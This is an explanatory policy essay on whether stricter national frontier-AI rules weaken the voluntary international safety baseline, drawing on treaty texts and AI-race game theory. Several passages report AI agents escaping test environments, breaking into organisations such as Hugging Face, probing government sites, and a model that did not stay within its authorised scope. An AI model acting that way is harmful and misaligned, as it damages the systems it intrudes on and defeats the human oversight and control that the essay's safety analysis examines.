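# Whether stricter national frontier-AI rules undermine an agreed international safety baseline

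## What countries have agreed on frontier AI, and the case against going further

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models. Since 2023 governments have negotiated a series of texts on how these companies should test their models, what they should disclose and when they should hold back. The safety practices that several countries agree on form a baseline, a minimum that may be binding or voluntary. Some countries and some American states have adopted stricter rules, and people disagree about how this affects the baseline. Critics expect a strict country to lose its developers, spur on its rivals and alienate the partners whose signatures it needs, while supporters expect it to lead other countries to raise their standards.

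Governments negotiate about frontier models because the risks extend beyond the country where a company builds them. A developer may train a model in one country and run it from data centres in another, and a customer in a third may use it to attack computers in a fourth. The model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, can cross a border like any other file. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Élysée, states that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact". Its signatories were concerned about misuse, above all for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and about loss of control, in which a system evades human monitoring and shutdown and people struggle to regain command of it.

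Events in the summer of 2026 made loss of control over AI a diplomatic issue. In July, OpenAI said its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into other organisations during tests, as The Straits Times reported in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

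### The texts so far

The earliest text is a voluntary code of conduct that the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, issued in October 2023 under the Hiroshima Process. It lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, including assessing risks before and after release, reporting publicly on models' capabilities and limits, sharing information about incidents and protecting model weights from theft. The G7 expected national law to go further. It offered the code for companies to use while governments developed more lasting and detailed regulation, and it accepted that jurisdictions would implement the actions in their own ways. Japan, which led the process, still treats it as the common base for AI governance. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said so again in November 2026, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026).

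The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only treaty among the texts. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States, Norway and Israel were among the first to sign. The convention binds only states that ratify it, and it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, to enter into force. Its subject also differs from that of the other texts. Parties undertake to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, chiefly where public authorities use them. For private companies, each party may either apply the treaty's obligations directly or take other measures to the same end. The convention does not cover national security, and it sets no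 test that a frontier model must pass. However, it addresses stricter national rules more clearly than any of the other texts. Article 22 preserves each party's freedom to grant "a wider measure of protection" than the convention provides.

Four days after the Council of Europe adopted its treaty, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, as well as Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, to explain how it would stay below them, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not. The companies were to publish these frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris organisers left follow-up out of the programme, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*,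 a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI. The commitments carry no penalties and don't address stricter law, although the companies agreed to seek input on their thresholds from their home governments where appropriate.

The day after the companies made their promises, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a statement in Seoul. The United States signed it, but China did not. The ministers named specific dangers, such as models that help people make chemical or biological weapons or that evade human oversight, and agreed to work towards shared criteria for when such risks become severe. This statement is voluntary too. It leaves each government to manage frontier risks within its own jurisdiction and sets no limit on how strictly it may do so.

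The next round came two years later. On 21 September 2026, while leaders were in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a short appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of the President of the Republic of Finland, carries the names of 22 leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa are among the countries listed. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list at the launch, as Hindustan Times (2026) noted.

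The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and outside evaluators who get enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses certain capability thresholds. The appeal is not binding, names no thresholds and contains nothing on stricter national rules, but its call for mandatory testing is relevant to them. A company cannot make testing truly mandatory for itself, because it can drop its own policy whenever it likes. Someone else has to require it, and until an international institution exists, that means national or European law.

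Seven weeks later President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about fifty political leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, but governments and newspapers have published conflicting lists of its signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. It also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and four civil-society bodies, including LawZero, the safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, gives the same six states, citing the Élysée.

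The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine countries. By dpa-AFX's count, those nine are the host and the eight countries whose leaders attended, so the Dutch list probably mixes up attendance and signature. Japan has said it did not sign. In *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), 10 Downing Street reported that the British prime minister had joined the call. Six is therefore the safer number, though the Call remains open and others may have joined since.

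Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Five of the six states that signed had already endorsed the September appeal, so France was the only new government. But AI developers also signed the Paris Call alongside heads of government, and its text was more specific than what the leaders had asked for in New York.

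They committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also committed to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. The governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised a need to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage. All the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to work on a common way of classifying incidents. The French and Dutch published versions list verification among the matters on which the participants urgently want results, but the Canadian version omits the word. This difference matters because a country can rely less on a minimum that nobody can verify.

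The Call is non-binding, as Global News noted in its report on Canada's signature. It contains no clause on stricter national rules, but its signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". That leaves the standard to each country. If Canada raised its standard, developers operating there would already have promised to comply with the new one.

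### Baseline, ceiling and savings clause

A baseline sets the minimum each party must do and allows it to do more. Article 22 of the Council of Europe convention is a savings clause, which preserves each party's right to give more protection than the convention requires. A party could therefore ban a use of AI that the convention permits without breaching the convention.

A ceiling takes away the right to set stricter rules. Outside AI, the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 gives people who buy goods online fourteen days to change their minds. Within the directive's scope, member states may not keep weaker or stricter provisions, apart from listed exceptions, so a government could not give its online shoppers thirty days. Lawyers call this combination of baseline and ceiling full harmonisation.

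None of the texts on frontier AI limits how strict national rules can be. Only the convention has a savings clause preserving a state's right to go further, but the others hardly need one, because a voluntary text cannot take away a parliament's power to legislate. A stricter national rule therefore cannot breach the present baseline in the legal sense, though trade law may separately limit how a state applies such a rule to foreign products.

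Where the agreed minimum is voluntary, a country can exceed it just by making it compulsory. A statute that required developers to do exactly what they promised in Paris, and fined them for failing, would already be a stricter national rule. The argument that such statutes undermine the agreement must be a claim about how rivals, developers and other governments respond to them.

### The case against going further

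That claim combines four predictions, and they stand or fall separately.

When a country makes its developers spend months on safety tests, competitors abroad may cut their own safety work to catch up or pull ahead. Because the risks cross borders, the strict country is exposed to them too, and may end up less safe than before it legislated. Much depends on whether those competitors can move faster. If they already work as fast as their chips and engineers allow, the strict country would still lose some of its lead, which may matter for other reasons, but it would not have made them more reckless.

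A stricter rule may lead developers to move some or all of their activity to places it does not reach. The share of the rule's effect lost this way is called leakage. If a rule removes twenty units of risk from the work it covers, but work carrying five units moves elsewhere, a quarter of the effect has leaked. The rule still reduces risk overall, and would increase it only if more than twenty units appeared elsewhere. People who cite leakage against a stricter rule often show only that some activity would move, which is a much weaker claim than that the rule would backfire.

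J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, raised a version of this worry at the Paris summit of February 2025, warning that excessive regulation could kill a booming industry, as Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris* reported. He was warning of closure rather than relocation, but either would leave fewer developers within reach of the strict country's law. The effect on the baseline is less obvious. A company that signed the Seoul commitments or the Paris Call is still a signatory after it moves, but it leaves behind the regulator who could have checked its promises, and it may arrive in a country whose authorities recognise a weaker standard.

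Incompatible duties may use up effort that could have gone into safety. If one state requires an incident report within fifteen days and another within three, a developer can satisfy both by reporting in three. But if two regulators demand separate tests for the same dangerous capability, with different tools, and neither accepts the other's results, the developer has to test twice. Few people can run such tests well, and their time is limited. The participants in Paris evidently had this problem in mind, since they named a clear, understandable and predictable regulatory framework as an area of consensus and plan common evaluation tools and standard formats. However, the objection applies to differences between rules more than to their strictness. Two lenient regimes with incompatible paperwork would waste just as much time, and little would be wasted if a strict regime used the common forms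 and only asked for more.

Partners may respond to stricter national rules by retaliating or refusing to sign international agreements. The Paris summit in February 2025 partly supports this prediction. Sixty-one countries, including China, signed its declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. In his speech there, Vance complained about European rules that burden American technology companies, which is close to what the argument predicts, but his speech doesn't show whether Washington would have signed if Europe's rules had been looser. Britain gave a nearly opposite reason, saying that the text was too vague about global governance and did not address national security enough.

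Japan's refusal in November 2026 is a different case. Takaichi told the Paris meeting that countries could share the goal of safe frontier AI and still take various approaches to it, including on oversight. Her chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said afterwards that Japan should not prejudge a specific approach at this stage, ASCII.jp reported. He was speaking of a voluntary common text, and the report of his remarks mentions no other country's domestic law. The episode suggests that a willing partner may reject even a mild text when it appears to favour one regulatory model. It is weaker evidence that a strict law in, say, Canada would have had the same effect.

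The strongest version of the case against going further is that the countries eager to legislate mostly do not host the leading developers. It holds that their rules burden companies that were already careful and miss those that were not, and that each new rule makes it harder to bring the United States and China into an agreement that would cover nearly everyone. On this view, a modest minimum standard that covers all the developers protects people better than a strict one that leaves out half of them. Vance and the Japanese government have each made part of this argument, but neither has made all of it.

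### The case for going further

Supporters of stricter rules make four predictions. The most ambitious is the ratchet, in which one party's stricter rule leads the others to raise the common minimum. Companies subject to the strict rule would like their competitors to meet it too, and may lobby for that abroad. Officials elsewhere can copy a text that has already been drafted and defended, and negotiators can use it as a starting point for a common standard.

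The British government seems to be planning on part of this. At the end of November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails: people can tell when an AI system goes wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that evaluates frontier models, is to publish details of new international standards for discussion and offer its expertise to other countries, so a national institution would supply the draft of a common standard. This is still a plan, and Burnham asked the companies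 for transparency, whereas a stricter national rule would have required it. If the Compact succeeds, it will therefore be better evidence that national expertise is valuable than that stricter national rules are.

The market-access effect can spread a strict rule abroad without diplomacy. A company that wants to sell in a large market must meet that market's rules, and it often follows them elsewhere too because one version of a product is cheaper than two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, because European Union rules often shape products sold outside the EU. Frontier models are so expensive to train that a developer will usually sell much the same model everywhere, so a test run for one market benefits customers in all of them. But a developer can also release a model late in the strict market, or not at all. And the effect works only on companies that want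 to sell there, so it doesn't reach a laboratory that keeps its best model for its own use.

A strict national rule can also show that a duty is workable. Until a country enforces the duty, opponents can say that no company could meet it without giving away secrets or stopping work, and nobody can show otherwise. US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis made the general argument in 1932, when he wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try experiments without risk to the rest of the country. Critics of stricter AI rules would dispute that such experiments are safe for others, because a rule in one country could make rivals elsewhere race harder. The case for trying strict rules in one country therefore depends partly on whether they have that effect.

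Existing laws may offer protection if the international baseline fails. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, criticised the September appeal in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, arguing that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate and that companies can carry on undisturbed in the meantime. He said the European Union and the American government could hold the leading developers to account immediately by enforcing existing European legislation and laws against computer intrusion. He believes politicians are losing control of the companies, not of the technology as they suppose.

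Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents of the Paris Call but expected it to fail, because it had no regulators to follow it up and voluntary standards had failed before. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, also said the Call lacked enforcement power, according to Stanciuc.

These critics are right that a promise without a regulator offers little security, but national law protects against less than they suggest. It applies to companies that build or sell in the country, and the models that broke into other organisations in the summer of 2026 did so while their developers were testing them. A country that neither hosted the developer nor had any say over its tests could have had the strictest sales rules in the world and still have had its organisations broken into.

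Supporters of stricter national rules argue that such rules could undermine little in the 2026 texts. The texts are voluntary, and neither the United States nor China has signed them, though both have pledged talks of their own. Supporters also argue that a country with a large market can enforce a rule now, find out whether it works, and give later negotiators more than intentions to agree on.

### Transparency, testing and restraint

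Rules for frontier models demand at least three different things, though both sides tend to speak of strictness as one quantity. The predictions apply more to some of these demands than to others. The analysis here is inferred from how the duties work, since no one has yet measured an effect of this kind from any of the international texts.

Transparency rules require a developer to publish its safety framework, describe what its model can do or report incidents. Complying takes staff time and may reveal some secrets, but it barely delays a release, so rivals gain little and the developer has little reason to leave the country. A more likely problem is that countries will require reports in conflicting formats. Transparency rules in one country also help others, because people anywhere can use the reports it makes public.

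Testing rules burden developers more. An outside evaluator needs access to the model, sometimes to versions without safeguards, and the developer may have to wait for the result before selling the model. A few weeks' delay matters when competitors are close. The burden depends heavily on whether other countries accept the results, since one demanding evaluation that every country recognises may take less time than five easy ones. Outside testing is also where a national rule can best show what is workable, because questions such as who gets access and how long they need can be answered only in practice.

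Restraint rules forbid a developer from training, using or releasing a model that crosses a certain line, or require it to pause. The worry about rivals is strongest for these rules, because a developer can lose ground for as long as it holds back. Market access also gives a country less leverage over foreign developers here. Refusing to let a dangerous model be sold may influence them, but a ban on training one binds only those who train within the country's borders. The international texts contain the least detail on restraint. In Seoul, each company promised to stop at thresholds it would choose itself. In Paris, the companies promised to build ways to shut a model down, but Stanciuc noted that the signatories agreed on no shared risk limits, so the Call doesn't specify when anyone would have to shut one down.

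## Whether restraint by one side makes its rivals speed up

An example with invented numbers makes the critics' prediction about rivals precise. A developer abroad is deciding whether to keep to the baseline. If it cut safety, it would gain G units by releasing its next model sooner. It would also lose 3 units from its share of the greater risk of disaster, and 2 units from a sanction, such as a fine or the loss of cautious customers. The developer keeps to the baseline if G is less than 5, so it complies at G = 4.

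Then the country where the developer's competitors work adopts a stricter rule. The competitors slow down and become easier to overtake, so G rises to 6 and the developer cuts safety. If the strict country also bars the sale of any model that falls short of its rule, the threat of losing this market raises the sanction to 4. The developer would then lose 7 units and gain 6 by cutting safety, so it complies again.

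The stricter rule does harm in this example only by pushing G above the cost of cutting safety, so a rise from 4 to 4.9 would have changed nothing. The sales condition would not have influenced a developer without customers in the strict country. G could also fall, because a developer that cuts corners for fear of being overtaken has less to fear once its competitors slow down. The dispute about rivals is about which way G moves, a question that several formal models bear on.

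Many people who oppose restraint have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this view in order to reject it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system at least as capable as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. In the dilemma, two countries get 3 units each if neither races to build AGI and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

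This is a reason not to hold back alone, but it doesn't show that restraint provokes rivals, because the rival would have raced anyway. A strict rule can make a rival speed up only if the rival would otherwise have held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt the payoffs, arguing that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too and that winning may not bring the dominance advocates of racing expect. If they are right, each country might prefer to hold back as long as the other does, and it is unclear how one country's restraint would affect the other.

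### When two firms would rather slow down

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. Their model contains no countries, though they think it might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Each firm chooses a speed between zero, which is a pause, and one, which is a full race, and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, which might stand for the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a fixed rate g between zero and one. If g is 0.5, the threshold advances as fast as the capability of a firm that develops at half speed.

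There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a yearly chance of a disaster that would end their profits for good. That chance may grow as the frontier moves further ahead of safety. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because models that are already too capable stay above the threshold until safety catches up.

A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. When both firms advance at full speed, each firm's profit therefore grows at α − β a year. Development costs nothing in the model, and the firms ignore harm to the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that counted this harm would find it easier to slow down.

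Suppose the two firms are equally capable and exactly at the threshold, and that the hazard above it is a constant, λ. The firms discount future profits at a rate r. If both race, each firm's future profits are worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)) times its current annual profit. If both pace, meaning that they advance along the threshold at speed g, profits grow more slowly but there is no hazard, and the multiple is 1/(r − g(α − β)). Pacing pays at least as well as racing when its denominator is no larger:

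r − g(α − β) ≤ r + λ − (α − β)

The discount rate cancels out, which leaves λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.10, firms that care only about profit would prefer pacing to racing only if the hazard were at least 0.05 a year. Racing would make profits grow by 10 per cent a year and pacing by 5 per cent, and a hazard of 0.05 cancels the difference. Over ten years, that hazard means a 39 per cent chance of disaster. These firms would keep racing at almost that level of risk, which is a good argument against letting them set the pace.

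This comparison shows which joint choice leaves the firms better off, but not whether either firm would stick to it. That depends on whether the choice is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs. Below a hazard of (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. This cutoff matches the one in the payoff comparison because a firm that abandons pacing can always secure at least what it would get if both raced. Between that level and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing at all times is not, since a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows.

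The upper cutoff depends only on α, because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth and still suffers from its rival's growth. If α is 0.30 and β is 0.20, the upper cutoff is 0.15. At hazards between 0.05 and 0.15, both firms would be better off if both paced, but they may race because each expects the other to.

Both cutoffs fall when safety research speeds up. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, they would drop to 0.02 and 0.06. A national rule that made developers fund and publish safety research could therefore make restraint more attractive to rivals abroad too, if those rivals could use the results.

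Fudenberg and Koh also calculate what happens when a firm with a small lead slows down to wait for its rival. If the rival also slows down once it catches up, both are safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has gained only a temporary respite and lost its lead. In their example, it then earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start. In both cases the rival develops at full speed until it catches up, so until then an observer can't tell whether it is taking advantage of the leader or will cooperate.

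### Laws that bind only one side

When the hazard lies between the two cutoffs, each firm can keep the other pacing by threatening to race permanently if the other stops. A firm that must pace by law, whatever its rival does, cannot make that threat. Fudenberg and Koh do not analyse such a law, but the table applies their payoffs to an example with g = 0.5, α = 0.30, β = 0.20, a constant hazard of 0.10 and a discount rate of 0.25. It gives the value of each firm's future profits as a multiple of its current annual profit.

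| What the firms do | Firm under the strict law | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Both race | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Only the rival races | 2.5 | 6.7 |

A rival that expects an immediate response paces, because pacing yields 5.0 and racing yields 4.0. If the law prevents a response, racing yields 6.7, so the rival races. In this case, a strict rule does make the rival speed up, and the country that adopted it ends up with a disadvantaged firm and a risk of disaster that joint pacing would have avoided.

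The critics' prediction is therefore sound, but only under narrow conditions. With these numbers, a rival would race regardless of the rule at a hazard below 0.05 and pace regardless of it above 0.15. The prediction also applies only to rules that slow development itself, which most transparency rules do not. Legislators could restore the threat by letting developers resume work if a foreign competitor crossed the same line. They could also make sales conditional on pacing, which would work in this example if losing the market cost the rival more than about 1.7 times its current annual profit.

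A rule on one side can also do harm without making anybody less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. The model does not include countries. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.3 has a 30 per cent chance of success and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, and at an enmity of 1 a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

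Suppose enmity is 1, the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, just low enough that overtaking it isn't worthwhile, and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a law that binds only the leader, but its effect is easy to calculate from their scoring rule. If the law requires a safety level of 0.35, the runner-up can win with just under 0.05, and the risk rises to about 95 per cent. If the law requires 0.9, the runner-up can win with just under 0.6, and the risk falls to about 40 per cent.

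The runner-up took no precautions before the law, so the law has not made it more reckless. The milder law is dangerous because it lets the less careful team win. The stricter law makes disaster less likely, but the rival still wins, and a government that fears a rival's win as much as a disaster would see no benefit.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. They also depend on the number of competitors. When nobody knows anyone's capability, and capabilities range from 0 to 1, two teams at an enmity of 1 choose a safety level of 0.5, while five teams choose 0.2. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They also find that splitting the industry among more firms raises total speed and the risk that comes with AGI. A national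 rule might therefore do harm if it led new developers to start up abroad while existing ones continued at home, and might help if it led small developers to merge. Neither model shows which is more likely.

### What rivals can see of each other

Companies use their most capable AI systems internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version of their model in which rivals see a firm's capability only after a fixed lag, when the firm deploys its system, rather than immediately. A firm can then race in secret during the lag and build a lead that its rival cannot undo by racing later.

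This makes pacing harder to sustain. Pacing remains impossible when the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it is possible with any lag when the hazard is high enough. In between, the firms can pace only if the lag is short enough. With the table's numbers, including a hazard of 0.10, the longest tolerable lag is about three years. With a hazard of 0.06, it is about six months. The inputs are invented, so the exact figures mean little, but they show that the firms can tolerate much less secrecy when they have only a slight interest in pacing.

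The result implies that strict transparency rules have to cover models in training or internal use, and have to bind both sides. A duty to publish a report when a model goes on sale does nothing about the lag, because rivals can already see the model by then. If only one country makes its developers disclose their internal progress, they can no longer race in secret, but their foreign rivals still can. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal development and reveal it before deployment. That would work across borders only if the rival trusted the evaluator and accepted one too.

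Armstrong and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. For two teams at an enmity of 1, with capabilities that range from 0 to 2, the model gives no risk of disaster if neither team knows either capability, a risk of 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both know both. A team has much more reason to cut safety when it learns that a rival is close behind than when it knows nothing. At lower enmity, however, the risk can be lower when both teams know both capabilities than when each knows only its own.

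*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) explains part of the disagreement. It keeps the basic design but makes the players states and adds luck, so the state with the better score is more likely to win but not certain to. It calls a race decisive when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge in very decisive races, as Armstrong and colleagues found, but safer in less decisive ones. There, states that learn they are far apart take fewer risks, and states that are close no longer gain enough from cutting safety to make it worthwhile.

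Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and rushed to build missiles. By 1961, when it learned of the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. In the satellite race, accurate information had made the United States speed up, because the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed that it was narrowly behind. These cases show that a country can speed up in response to either a mistaken belief or accurate information about its rival, but the researchers chose them to illustrate their model, so they cannot test it.

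In all three models, the effect of information about a rival probably depends on what a firm can do with it. In the two that follow Armstrong's design, each side chooses its safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only change how much risk it takes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond repeatedly, so each can make its restraint depend on the other's. Development in 2026 looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, since companies release several AI models a year, but a company that expected one decisive breakthrough might behave as if it had only one choice to make.

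A transparency rule could have an evaluator confirm that a developer had kept to an agreed pace, without publishing how its unreleased models compare with everyone else's. Publishing safety frameworks and incident reports is less likely to make rivals speed up, because these documents reveal little about who is ahead.

### Countries that might stop for their own sake

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (May 2026), models two states that each decide once whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that wins while pausing causes none. The outcome depends most on the cost of catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win. It also depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much more winning is worth than losing, and how certain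 the states are that superintelligence is possible.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas give two thresholds for when the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty. If its rival pauses, a state prefers to pause too once it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If its rival races, that threshold rises to about 8.9 times. Between the two thresholds, in what the researchers call the world of trust, both states pause if they trust each other and race if they do not.

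At the levels of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plot, a state is always more willing to pause when its rival pauses than when its rival races, so one side's restraint never makes the other race when it would otherwise have paused. The closest case is what they call subversion, in which a leader is worried enough to pause and a laggard races for its small chance of overtaking. But the laggard would have raced even if the leader had raced too, so the leader's pause improves the laggard's chance of winning without changing its decision.

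This is useful to supporters of stricter rules, but it depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Each state can only race or pause, so the model cannot represent a state that is already racing and then cuts its safety further. It also contains no baseline that a state could exceed. Roussel and colleagues set the 15 per cent themselves, drawing on surveys of experts, and nobody can observe how bad a government thinks a catastrophe would be. They argue that governments are becoming more worried, citing polls, open letters and the new safety institutes. This evidence shows concern, but not that a government would give up a technological lead because of it. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence.

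A laggard's decision may also depend on whether it catches up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a model of rival states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it draws level with the leader. A strict national rule could therefore do harm by slowing the leader enough for the laggard to catch up. *The IAEA Solution*, a related model, offers a possible remedy in which the laggard gives up one line of technology in return for access to the leader's discoveries in others. The strict country could use its lead to bargain for such a pact, which can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer because both sides gain from keeping it.

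### Weak standards for the wrong firms

Countries that do not host a frontier developer may be able to regulate only the firms that adapt its models for local use. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied the effect of a minimum standard that binds only those firms. In their model, a general-purpose developer builds an AI with an initial level of safety, and a specialist adapts it and may make it safer. The two share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. The model does not include countries or rival developers, so it cannot show whether restraint by one side makes its rivals speed up.

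In the paper's simplest example, the final safety level without regulation is 0.5, with each firm contributing 0.25 if the two split the revenue equally. A regulator then requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49. The developer stops investing in safety because it can count on the specialist to reach the minimum. The specialist does all the safety work and loses nearly all its profit, and the product's safety level falls slightly, to 0.49.

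Laufer and colleagues prove that in their basic model, whenever the two firms share revenue, some standard below the level they would reach without regulation will backfire like this. The effect depends on the developer moving first and knowing that the specialist will pay to make up the difference. A standard at or above the unregulated level cannot have this effect, although one that is too demanding may drive the specialist out of business.

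In the same example, regulating both firms solves the problem. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did without regulation. Each had been holding back because it could not rely on the other to invest, and the law requires both to do so. The model therefore does not support the view that modest standards are prudent. But a country that can regulate only downstream firms has reason to worry. It could press for duties on developers in the international baseline, or make access to its market depend on what the developer has done.

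### Company restraint in 2026

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The policy sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

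The change fits the idea that holding back alone puts a company at a disadvantage, and it shows how fragile a voluntary commitment can be. It does not show that Anthropic's old pledge had made anyone else speed up. The new condition also differs from the one that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms that are level hold back as long as the other does too. A company that will pause only when it is well ahead offers a rival that has caught up nothing in return for holding back.

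Some AI companies showed restraint again in the summer, after AI agents had broken into other organisations during tests. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it held off its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

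In late September OpenAI again paused the training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal safety tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

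Much of what rivals said in those months favored restraint. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit embedded outside evaluators, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI.

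According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

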